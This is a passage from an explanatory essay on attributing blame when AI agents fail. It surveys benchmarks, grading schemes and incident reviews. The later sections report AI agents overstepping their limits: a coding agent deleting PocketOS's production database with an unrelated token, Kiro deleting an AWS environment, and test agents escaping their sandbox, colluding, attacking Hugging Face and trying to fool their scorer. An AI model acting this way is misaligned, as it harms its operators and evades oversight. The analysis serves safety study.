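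| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 330 | 173 (52%) |
| Programming | 488 | 201 (41%) |
| Difficult questions with web search | 146 | 32 (22%) |
| Medical questions with web browsing | 335 | 149 (44%) |

In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1. The web-search questions had the lowest rate, partly because the agent had often failed to find the information it needed, and rewording a step can't supply that information.

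These figures need some caution. Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected programs, but for the two web tasks they had a language model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. They checked 30 repairs by hand for each web task and found that about nine in ten were right. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of which method they used for the maths problems. The programming figures are inconsistent, since the 488 failures and 523 successes total 1,011, but the same row lists only 947 problems.

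The language model that proposed corrections also received the right answer, but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the web-search questions and by 6 on the medical ones. This matters for the causal claim because a model that knows the answer may be able to rescue a run at step 9 even though the mistake was at step 3. The score would then identify a step where the run could have been saved, which is useful to know, but not the step where it went wrong.

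A failed run can also succeed on a second try by luck, as 46% did in the experiment with group orders and bookings. When a step scores 1 because one of three corrections worked, the run might also have succeeded if rerun without any correction. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares whole distributions of outcomes.

Changing one step at a time is still only a but-for test, so two steps that each issued a delete command could both score 0.

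### Changing a plan

Sometimes an agent fails because its plan is bad, even though every step is reasonable given that plan. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, distinguish such failures from local slips like a missing bracket in a command. For example, a user asks an agent for a footballer's statistics from espn.com, but the agent searches for the player and clicks through to Wikipedia. An investigator can correct the click to Wikipedia, but the agent may have settled on the wrong site earlier.

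One study examined a web agent based on a language model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of actions available on the page, but in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it chose something that was not on the list. It often tried to use a search box on a page that had none, apparently because it had already decided to search.

Aghzal and colleagues first looked for the cause in particular parts of the network. The best combination they found, which strengthened some parts and weakened others, corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. They then trained a probe to recognise when the model was about to invent an action, and steered the model along the direction the probe found. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When they presented the same list of actions in a different text format, the correction rate fell to 58%, so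 the direction apparently captures something about the format as well as the plan.

Replaying the run with a different list was no easier. When they removed the valid action the model had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases. After that, the agent saw different pages, so they could no longer compare the two runs step by step.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that failures like these spread over many components and steps, so methods that test one component at a time can't fully explain them. Changing components had little effect, which supports this conclusion for the components they tried. It is weaker evidence that a plan was the cause, because nobody changed the plan itself. A probe could predict an invented action fairly well before the model began to write it, which fits an early decision but doesn't show when the model made it. They present their work as a position paper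 with a case study of one model, and don't rule out that other methods would do better.

### Grading agents by their messages

When several agents work together, the natural unit may be a message from one agent to another. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which every agent signs its messages and cites the ones it is acting on. Each message is a variable that is either present or absent. Each required action that nobody took is also a variable, such as an order to stop that a supervisor should have given.

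Audita first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then applies Halpern's definition to the rest and replays the incident to check each cause. An agent's grade is

the largest value of 1/(|X| + |W|)

over all the causes X that include one of its messages.

The first of these stages plays the same role as the variables R and Q in the example with two delete commands. Du and Chen simulate a factory accident in which two agents each order a machine to speed up. In one version, both orders take effect and either alone would have caused the accident, so each agent's grade is 1/2. In the other, a lock stops the second order from reaching the machine, so the grades are 1 and 0. The agents' messages are identical in both versions, so anyone who reads only the messages has to grade both the same way and will get one of them wrong.

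In another test, several language models solved maths problems and another, the aggregator, combined their answers. An ordinary label would name only the solver that made the mistake. Du and Chen also included the aggregator's duty to combine the answers correctly, and 138 of 145 failures then had both a solver and the aggregator as causes. Audita's grades had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model acting as a judge. But Du and Chen defined the correct grades by the same theory of causes and duties that Audita uses, so the comparison doesn't show that the theory is right.

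Du and Chen also wanted to stop agents from changing their grades by splitting up their messages differently. Suppose agent B sends one command that deletes the records, which gives it a grade of 1. If B instead sends the command in three parts and removing any one of them would save the records, each part has a grade of 1 and B's grade stays the same. Du and Chen prove that this holds whenever one agent's messages matter only in combination, provided that adding a message can never prevent the harm.

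The proof doesn't cover duplicate commands. An agent could still lower its own grade, and another agent's, by repeating a command. Suppose B sends the whole command twice, each copy is enough on its own, and both pass Audita's first stage. Saving the records then requires removing both copies, so B's grade falls from 1 to 1/2. If agent A also sent a sufficient command, B's duplicate lowers A's grade from 1/2 to 1/3, although A did nothing differently.

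The grade doesn't determine blame either. Under Audita, an agent is culpable only if it was a cause and also violated a duty registered in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard for duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every message, replay and grade and still blame different agents because they apply different standards for duties.

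Audita also can't grade influences missing from its record. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents to unrecorded channels, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not shift it onto anyone else. The administrator who widened the storage agent's permissions in a different system would get no grade, no matter how the messages were divided.

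## What experts blame when they read agent logs

Developers often diagnose a failure by reading the log, because replaying a run costs money and may be impossible if the websites and files have changed since. *Failure attribution* means naming the agent, step or component responsible for a failed run. A run often involves several agents, such as an orchestrator that plans and assigns the work, an agent that browses the web and another that writes code.

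### One agent and one step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. It consists of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, experts named one responsible agent and one step.

The formal definition resembles a but-for test. Take a failed run, correct the mistake at step *t*, leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. If the run now succeeds, step *t* is a *decisive error*. The step to blame is

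*t*\* = the smallest *t* that is a decisive error

Nobody ran the corrected versions, so the experts had to imagine them. The test is also easy to pass because later steps are adjusted too. Suppose the agents make mistakes at steps 4, 9 and 12. If we correct step 4 and everything afterwards goes right, no mistakes are left and the run should succeed. So *t*\* is 4, even if the mistake at step 4 was trivial. In effect, the definition selects the first mistake, and which step that is depends on what the expert counts as a mistake.

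The written instructions differed slightly from the definition. They told the expert to choose the agent with the most serious mistake if several had made mistakes, and to choose one even if no agent had made an obvious mistake. If the browsing agent makes a small slip at step 4 and the coding agent makes a disastrous one at step 9, an expert would choose step 4 under the definition but step 9 under the instructions.

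The three experts spent about 84 hours on the logs. They marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain and discussed these until everyone agreed. Each log initially went to only one expert, so we can't tell from the benchmark how often three people working separately would have named the same step.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the agent and step that the experts had named. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, averaged over two kinds of system (teams assembled by an algorithm and one designed by people) and over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

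| How GPT-4o read the log | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random, for comparison | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| The whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1 | 14.2 |

One method gave the best results for agents and another gave the best results for steps. The best result for steps was barely above chance, and reading the whole log at once did worse than guessing.

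### Three experts, every step

GPT-4o may have been bad at the task, or many of these logs may have no single right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, using a benchmark called MP-Bench. They collected 289 logs and hired three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Each expert worked alone and judged every step of every log. For each step they faulted, the experts gave a reason and described what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

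| Who blamed the step | Share of all steps that anyone blamed |
|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two experts | 27.8% |
| One expert | 56.1% |

The last figure makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was, because a step that all three experts blamed counts only once. For every 1,000 blamed steps, the experts assigned blame about 1,600 times (162 × 3 + 278 × 2 + 561). Only 35% of these judgments came from an expert who was alone in blaming the step. When one expert blamed a step, a randomly chosen second expert also blamed it about 48% of the time. The table also leaves out the steps that nobody blamed, on which all three agreed.

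In and colleagues think that experts disagree because they have different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code.

Suppose a user asks how many rainy days a city had last year. At step 2, the orchestrator tells the coding agent to download weather data and count the days. At step 3, the coding agent writes a script that leaves out December. At step 5, the orchestrator submits the wrong total. The web-first analyst blames step 2, because the orchestrator should have looked for the official figure. The code-first analyst sees nothing wrong with step 2 and blames the script at step 3.

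If a web search and a correct script would both have produced the right answer, each analyst has found a but-for cause and neither has misread the log. They can both apply the rule "blame the first mistake" and still name different steps, because they disagree about whether step 2 was a mistake. Their dispute would be factual if the code-first analyst said that no website published the total, because somebody could check that.

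Different standards among experts probably don't explain all the disagreement in MP-Bench. The logs from its hand-designed system have 33 steps on average, and an expert can overlook something. One could test this by showing each expert the others' reasons and seeing which of their judgments the expert then accepts.

The experts also had to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions, rather than pick one decisive step, and their instructions allowed for runs that ended with the right answer. Two experts might therefore agree about what ruined a run but disagree about several minor errors. The 56.1% is strong evidence that people apply different standards or degrees of care to individual steps, but much weaker evidence that they would name different root causes.

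In and colleagues also argue that models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They ran six models three times on each log, ranked the steps by the number of runs in which the model blamed them, and compared this ranking with one based on how many experts blamed each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled teams and 0.44 on the longer logs from the hand-designed system. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13, respectively.

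These models found much of what the experts found. But most of them were newer than GPT-4o, and the scoring was more generous because a ranking gets some credit for placing the right step second. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from asking for a ranking instead of a single answer.

### What coarser units cost

Experts might agree more often if they had to name only an agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report agreement for both units in TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. They use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the amount expected by chance:

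alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Suppose that annotators choosing at random would disagree about the agent 70% of the time and about the step 95% of the time. The annotators would then have disagreed about the agent in about 20% of cases ((1 − 0.72) × 70%) and about the step in about 34% ((1 − 0.64) × 95%).

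This is far more agreement than MP-Bench might lead us to expect, but the tasks were different. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step per run, had the agents' full inputs, and shared a rule for choosing. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because Chen and colleagues divided the logs among the three annotators for the first round and don't report how many logs had more than one reader.

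Their rule also differs from the one in Who&When because it selects the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, given what each agent is supposed to do. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such errors approves it. Under their rule, the verifier is responsible. Under the Who&When definition, the first mistake would be the invented fact. An annotator who applied one rule correctly to this run would therefore score zero for it on the other benchmark.

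Each step belongs to one agent, so people who agree on the step also agree on the agent, and outright mismatches can't be more common for agents than for steps. But "the browsing agent" is a coarse variable. A developer can change that agent's instructions, its language model or its browser, and these changes may have different effects. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't measure accuracy for agents, because an agent's name doesn't reveal the cause and a method can score well by always guessing the agent that fails most often.

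Coarse labels are more useful for finding general causes. GPT-4o was often wrong about single logs in Who&When, but over all the logs from the hand-designed system, it correctly identified the browsing agent as the one most often responsible, whichever of three ways it read them. That might be enough for a team deciding which agent to improve first, but to prevent a particular failure from recurring, the team would need to know what the browsing agent did.

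A range of steps is a compromise between the two. On the hand-designed system's logs, reading the whole log at once came within one step of the right answer 12% of the time and within five steps 43% of the time. Reading 11 steps instead of 100 saves an engineer a lot of work, although 11 steps would be most of the run in the shortest logs.

How a log is divided into steps is also a choice. Chen and colleagues found that Who&When splits the choice of the next agent into several steps, while TraceElephant does not. The same system's runs therefore look much longer in Who&When, although it calls its language model about equally often in both (28.8 and 29.3 times on average). Finer steps make it easier for annotators to disagree about which step caused the failure and for models to pick the wrong one.

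Some disagreement also comes from missing information. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When logs. In TraceElephant, adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised a model's accuracy from 17% to 30% at identifying the step responsible for a failure, and from 54% to 66% at identifying the agent responsible. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy by another 3 percentage points.

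### Categories and hierarchies

Several methods organise the log before looking for a cause, and how they organise it affects which causes they can find. The simplest method classifies failures using a fixed list, such as the 14 categories of MAST. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that researchers have used MAST to summarise more than 1,600 runs and found that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models.

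MAST can therefore include causes that belong to no single step, but its labels apply to whole runs, so a developer can't tell from them where to look. A fixed list can also omit a problem specific to one company. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that developers derive categories from their own logs. It cites a guide that suggests reading at least 100 logs, noting the first thing that went wrong in each, and sorting these notes into five to ten themes.

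Bi and colleagues combine categories with steps. Their program, AgentScope, turns a log into a graph that records the purpose, reasoning and actions of each step and how the steps depend on each other. A language model then checks the graph for ten kinds of failure. To detect "action mismatch", for example, it checks whether each action fits the purpose stated just before it. Another kind, "step loop", means the agents repeat themselves without making progress. Finally, the model chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

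Bi and colleagues disagree with the expert label for one log in Who&When. The experts blamed step 4, where the browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting the information the team needed. Bi and colleagues consider this a reasonable intermediate step. They think the decisive problem came around steps 11 and 15, when the agent kept clicking on the same page even after the orchestrator had refined its instructions. The run ended because a content filter blocked one of the orchestrator's requests.

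These labels don't contradict each other, because the experts named the earliest mistake and Bi and colleagues named the one they thought most important. The content filter is a third candidate, but the Who&When format can't record it because it isn't an agent. To find out whether step 4 mattered, somebody would have to correct it and see whether the agent still got stuck.

AgentScope did well on 303 runs where its developers had inserted failures. Using GPT-5.1 without access to the correct answers, it found the exact step of the failure in 31% of runs, compared with 1% and 3% for two simpler methods. But the inserted failures came from the same ten categories that AgentScope looks for, so this test can't reveal causes outside those categories. With the same model on Who&When, AgentScope did no better than reading one step at a time.

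The wide permissions behind the deleted customer records are one such cause. AgentScope has a category for failed commands, including those that fail because an agent lacks permission, but none for permissions that are too wide.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a method that divides a run into subtasks, each subtask into the agents that worked on it, and each agent's work into steps. A language model writes what each subtask should have achieved and what evidence would prove it. CHIEF then works backwards from the subtasks that failed to the agents and steps responsible.

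CHIEF is also designed to separate causes from their consequences. When agents are stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same order despite repeated errors. If the planner tries new approaches and the agent carrying them out keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent. It disregards mistakes that a later step corrected.

With the correct answers available, CHIEF found the right step in 52% of the Who&When logs from automatically assembled teams and 29% of those from the hand-designed system. A method that reruns the failed task many times found the right step in 41% of the hand-designed system's logs, but used about eight times as much text. Organising the log into a graph was not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the graph for the hand-designed system's logs, it identified the right step more often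 (19%, up from 5%) but the right agent less often (38%, down from 50%).

In disagreements like the one about rainy days, CHIEF's answer depends on the standard it sets for each subtask. It bases the subtasks on solved examples of similar problems. If those examples start with a web search, CHIEF may count the orchestrator's code-first plan as a failure, but if they start with code, it may accept the plan and blame the script. A language model infers the "causal graph" from the log, and nobody has checked the graph by intervening. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the graph can carry over into the diagnosis. They also acknowledge that CHIEF may not suit failures that build up from many small errors, because it looks for one decisive cause.

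### Looking harder for one cause

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, take nearly the opposite view to In and colleagues. They define the root cause as the first divergence from a correct run, and think that models miss it because they settle on a plausible answer before reading enough of the log. Results from TraceElephant make this explanation credible. In runs of its hand-designed team, a model found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where an error may have no visible effect until much later.

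Raj and colleagues tested their view on 50 failures with a median log length of 286,000 tokens, far longer than the logs in Who&When. After a model had given an answer, they told it three more times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. In a comparison test, they told it only to reconsider. The table gives *F1* scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

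| | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Opus improved more when told to search further than when told to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved just as much with either instruction, so its improvement doesn't show that unread evidence had been the problem. On two other benchmarks with long logs, searching further helped both models more than reconsidering did, though on one of these Opus's improvement was two more correct answers out of 33.

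It did not help on short logs, where GPT-5.5's score on part of Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437 and Opus's from 0.373 to 0.349. Raj and colleagues explain that the models had already read almost everything, so the extra prompts only pressured them to change their answers. This also means that half or more of the errors on these logs had some other source. The models may have reasoned badly or applied a different standard from the experts'.

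Some failures come from defects in the test rather than from the agent, such as a grading program that doesn't match the instructions. Opus identified only 5% of these failures at first, but 50% after one more round of searching, with no false alarms. It could do this partly because it had access to the settings and the grader's output as well as the agent's steps, and partly because its list of categories included such defects.

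Raj and colleagues suspect that some of their categories overlap, and they acknowledge that human labels for such long logs may be unreliable. An expert who overlooked the missing December in the weather script could find it by searching more. But more searching won't settle whether the orchestrator should have started with a web search, because both analysts have already read step 2. If the company writes a rule that agents must look for official figures first, step 2 becomes a mistake by a standard both analysts share, and later runs of this kind will have a first divergence that a search can find.

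## Incident reviews of deployed agents

Someone who labels a log can blame a failure only on what the log contains. People who review a real incident can also look at permissions, backups, training and decisions that managers made months earlier, so they have to decide how far to extend the review. They often have a stake in the conclusion, because they built the agent, sold it or lost data because of it.

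### What investigation manuals look for

Accident researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared what eight accident investigation manuals assume about how accidents happen, which kinds of factors they cover, and what activities make up an investigation. All eight relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, in which, roughly, several weaknesses combine to let a sequence of events end in an accident. The manuals generally covered factors related to people, technology, organisations and information.

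Lundberg and colleagues argue that the causes investigators find reflect the accident model they started with. The organisation then typically fixes those causes, so a factor left out of the investigation manual may also go unfixed.

Because the comparison covers manuals rather than finished investigations, it is good evidence of what investigators are told to look for but weaker evidence of what they find. An experienced investigator might ignore the manual, or might look for the same causes without one. To measure a manual's effect, researchers could give many teams the same accident, assign each team a manual at random, and compare the causes they report. They would need manuals that use different kinds of accident model, and these eight don't differ in that way.

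People can also keep believing an accident model after accidents that ought to refute it. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, major accidents have proved safety theories wrong, but sometimes only until somebody reinterpreted the accident in hindsight to fit the old theory. This is circular in the same way as counting an action as an intervention only when it has the predicted effect. A reviewer who believes that agents fail because people misuse them can explain almost any failure that way, since some person always granted the access or wrote the instructions.

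Fashions in causes change as well. Accident research concentrated first on technical failures, then on human error, and later on organisations.

### Factor lists and reporting duties

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three categories of factors in incidents. *System factors* are choices that developers make in designing and building the agent. *Contextual factors* include the tools available to the agent and the web pages it reads. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in functions such as understanding information and making decisions. For example, a web page might contain malicious text that hijacks an agent's goals. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor. The developer could filter inputs better, block such pages, or both.

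Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between system and contextual factors can be unclear. This ambiguity matters most when someone counts incidents by category. If one company files missing confirmations under "system" and another files them under "context", their statistics will differ even if their agents fail in the same ways.

In this framework, cognitive errors are closest to the incident and arise because of the other two kinds of factors. This fits the malicious web page, which leads the agent to a bad decision. Wide permissions can work differently. In the invented case of the deleted customer records, they didn't make the language model choose deletion, but they allowed its choice to do damage. A reviewer who assumes that every factor acts through the agent's decision could therefore miss that narrowing permissions protects the records even if the agent decides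 just as badly.

The EU's AI Act makes providers mainly responsible for reporting serious incidents. A provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Article 73 sets more detailed rules for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, once its high-risk requirements apply to them. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation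 of the causes.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system indirectly leads to. A provider therefore probably can't avoid the duty to report by naming a human mistake as the root cause if its system also contributed. But ordinary coding agents are usually not high-risk systems under the Act, so most of what the public knows about their failures comes from companies, customers and journalists.

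### Amazon's outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became unavailable to some customers. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. According to TechTarget, one of the newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

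Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role (a set of permissions), and not AI. It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change. It also said the event affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions.

In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. If Kiro chose to delete the environment and its role allowed it to, then either a different choice or a narrower role would have prevented the outage. The newspaper's sources and Amazon named different parts of the same causal chain. Their accounts conflict only over the words "not AI", which are ambiguous.

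One possible meaning is that misconfigured roles can cause outages whether or not anyone uses AI. This general causal claim is almost certainly true, but it leaves open whether Kiro's choice was an actual cause in December. The other possible meaning is that Kiro's choice made no difference, because an engineer with the same role and problem would have done the same. Amazon seems to have come close to this claim when it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, in a response included in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

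Amazon could test the claim that the agent's involvement was a coincidence by giving Kiro and a group of engineers the same problem and permissions in a copy of the system. Suppose Kiro deleted the environment in 30 of 100 trials and the engineers in 1 of 100. Narrower permissions would have prevented all 31 deletions, but it would still be misleading to call Kiro's involvement a coincidence.

"User error" is also a coarse variable. One person may have given the role too much access, while others let the agent work unsupervised. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a source who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". So even the newspaper's sources didn't blame only the agent. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use, among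 the safeguards it added afterwards. Correcting the role's access would have removed the error that Amazon named, but Amazon's stated root cause doesn't mention the lack of review by a second person.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The *Financial Times* reported at least two outages involving AI tools, and Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's records could settle this, but TechRadar reports that the company never published its internal report on the December event. The two sides' descriptions of that event's size are easier to reconcile. Thirteen hours is a long time for a customer who needs the service, even if Amazon considers the interruption "brief" because little else stopped working.

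Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions rather than the agent. That could explain its choice of variable, but it doesn't make the permissions any less of a cause. The newspaper's sources may also have had motives, but readers can't judge those motives because the sources are unnamed.

A similar dispute followed outages in Amazon's retail business in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon later said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that its systems had allowed an engineering team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. The deletion shows that people at Amazon considered AI as a cause and then dropped it, but it doesn't show why. They may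 have been protecting the company's image, or they may have checked the incidents and found no such pattern. To tell which, an outsider would need the list of incidents and the failure rate of changes made without AI.

### PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the incident in a post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

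The agent was working on a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of a system for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and, according to Crane, didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, which were stored on the volume itself.

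Railway's published account agrees with this sequence in outline. The incident had at least five causes, and different companies controlled them.

| Link in the chain | Who could have changed it | What changing it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Cursor, Anthropic | Prevented the deletion |
| The agent could read the file with the token | PocketOS | Prevented this use of the token |
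| The token allowed deletions | Railway | Made the request fail |
| Deletions took effect at once | Railway | Made the deletion reversible |
| The backups were in the same volume | Railway, PocketOS | Allowed a quick recovery |

Crane blames Cursor for safeguards that didn't work, but he blames Railway more because its design affects all its customers. He describes the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup design, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also reports that he emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

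In Railway's account, Abdelwahab explains that the company's programming interface had always carried out any authenticated request because automated scripts relied on this. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent bypassed such protections by going directly to an older interface. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived, valid for the whole account, and left on a developer's machine.

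Railway and Crane describe the same token by different properties. Crane emphasises how much the token allowed, which Railway had decided. Railway also mentions where the agent found it, which was up to PocketOS. Both properties were but-for causes. Railway and Crane would disagree about the facts only over a question such as whether Railway had warned customers what the token could do. Crane says it had not, and anyone could check this by looking at the page where customers created tokens.

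A third account shows how a reporting form can determine which cause is recorded. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and has to explain why each entry counts as one. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. The explanation is true but incomplete, because a monitor that covers only how AI contributed will tend to include the agent's decision and omit the role of the backups. Someone who used its entries to count the causes of data loss would then overestimate how often the model alone was at fault.

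The choice of outcome also affects which causes an explanation includes. When Crane wrote his post, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. That leaves a long outage to explain, but no permanent data loss. The location of the backups was a cause of the outage's length but not of the deletion.

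Railway's main fix was to make deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours as well. An agent could still delete a volume by mistake, but somebody would have time to undo it. This addresses Crane's complaint about immediate deletion, but doesn't by itself provide the limits he also wanted on what a token can do.

Crane relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Models' explanations after the fact are unreliable, as Palisade's shutdown tests showed. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive *git* commands, but git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A broader rule might have prevented the deletion, so the explanations "the agent ignored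 its rules" and "the rules didn't clearly cover this action" have different remedies.

The guess is a more useful clue because investigators could test it. They could restart the agent in a simulated environment just before the deletion, tell it that the volume also held production data, and see whether it still went ahead. If it usually stopped, the mistaken belief was probably a cause. If it usually went ahead, the confession would be a poor guide to what to fix, as it was for the model that kept attacking real people after researchers corrected its mistake about them.

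Both companies had an interest in the variables they chose. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, so it helped him to show that PocketOS had followed its vendors' advice. Railway was promoting its service to people who use coding agents, so it helped to describe the problem as an old interface that it had already changed. These interests affected what the companies emphasised more than what they claimed had happened. Railway's repair even went against its interest, because it amounted to admitting that the old behaviour was unsafe for agents.

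### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Two reviews appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged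 more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. OpenAI also names failures of its own, including training that had rewarded cheating and a slow response to early warnings. The two reviews cover different parts of the chain:

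| Possible cause | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and probing of systems | Names it | Outside the agreed scope |
| Many tasks were impossible | Names it | Name it |
| Agents could keep working for days | Names it | Name it |
| Agents influenced one another | Names it | Name it |
| Agents misunderstood how the test was scored | Names it | Name it and give it more weight |
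| The test ran without production safeguards | Names it | Outside the agreed scope |
| Staff didn't act on early warnings | Names it | Outside the agreed scope |

The outside investigators did not necessarily reject the causes missing from the right-hand column, because they had agreed with OpenAI to examine only seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. According to OpenAI's own report, agents first left messages for one another during training in May, which was too early for the investigation to cover.

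### What the agents wanted

The reviews seem to disagree about the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes it as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in an unintended way, and says that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Their evidence is that the agents had little need for stolen answers. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours of starting the message board they had a general way to produce the answers the test expected. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn more about it from records at Hugging Face.

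OpenAI's summary gives much the same explanation for why agents kept going after they had the answers. So the accounts may partly describe different stages, in which agents first went to Hugging Face hoping to find solutions and many then stayed because of the scorer. Whether the scorer was the main motive overall is still a factual question, which investigators could address by comparing the reasons agents wrote down before they joined the attack.

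The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have submitted what they had and received full marks. If somebody had told them this at the start, they would probably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, which would make their mistaken belief a but-for cause of the attack. Correcting that belief would be easy, but it would be a bad fix because the agents would have cheated sooner.

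### How strong the evidence is for each cause

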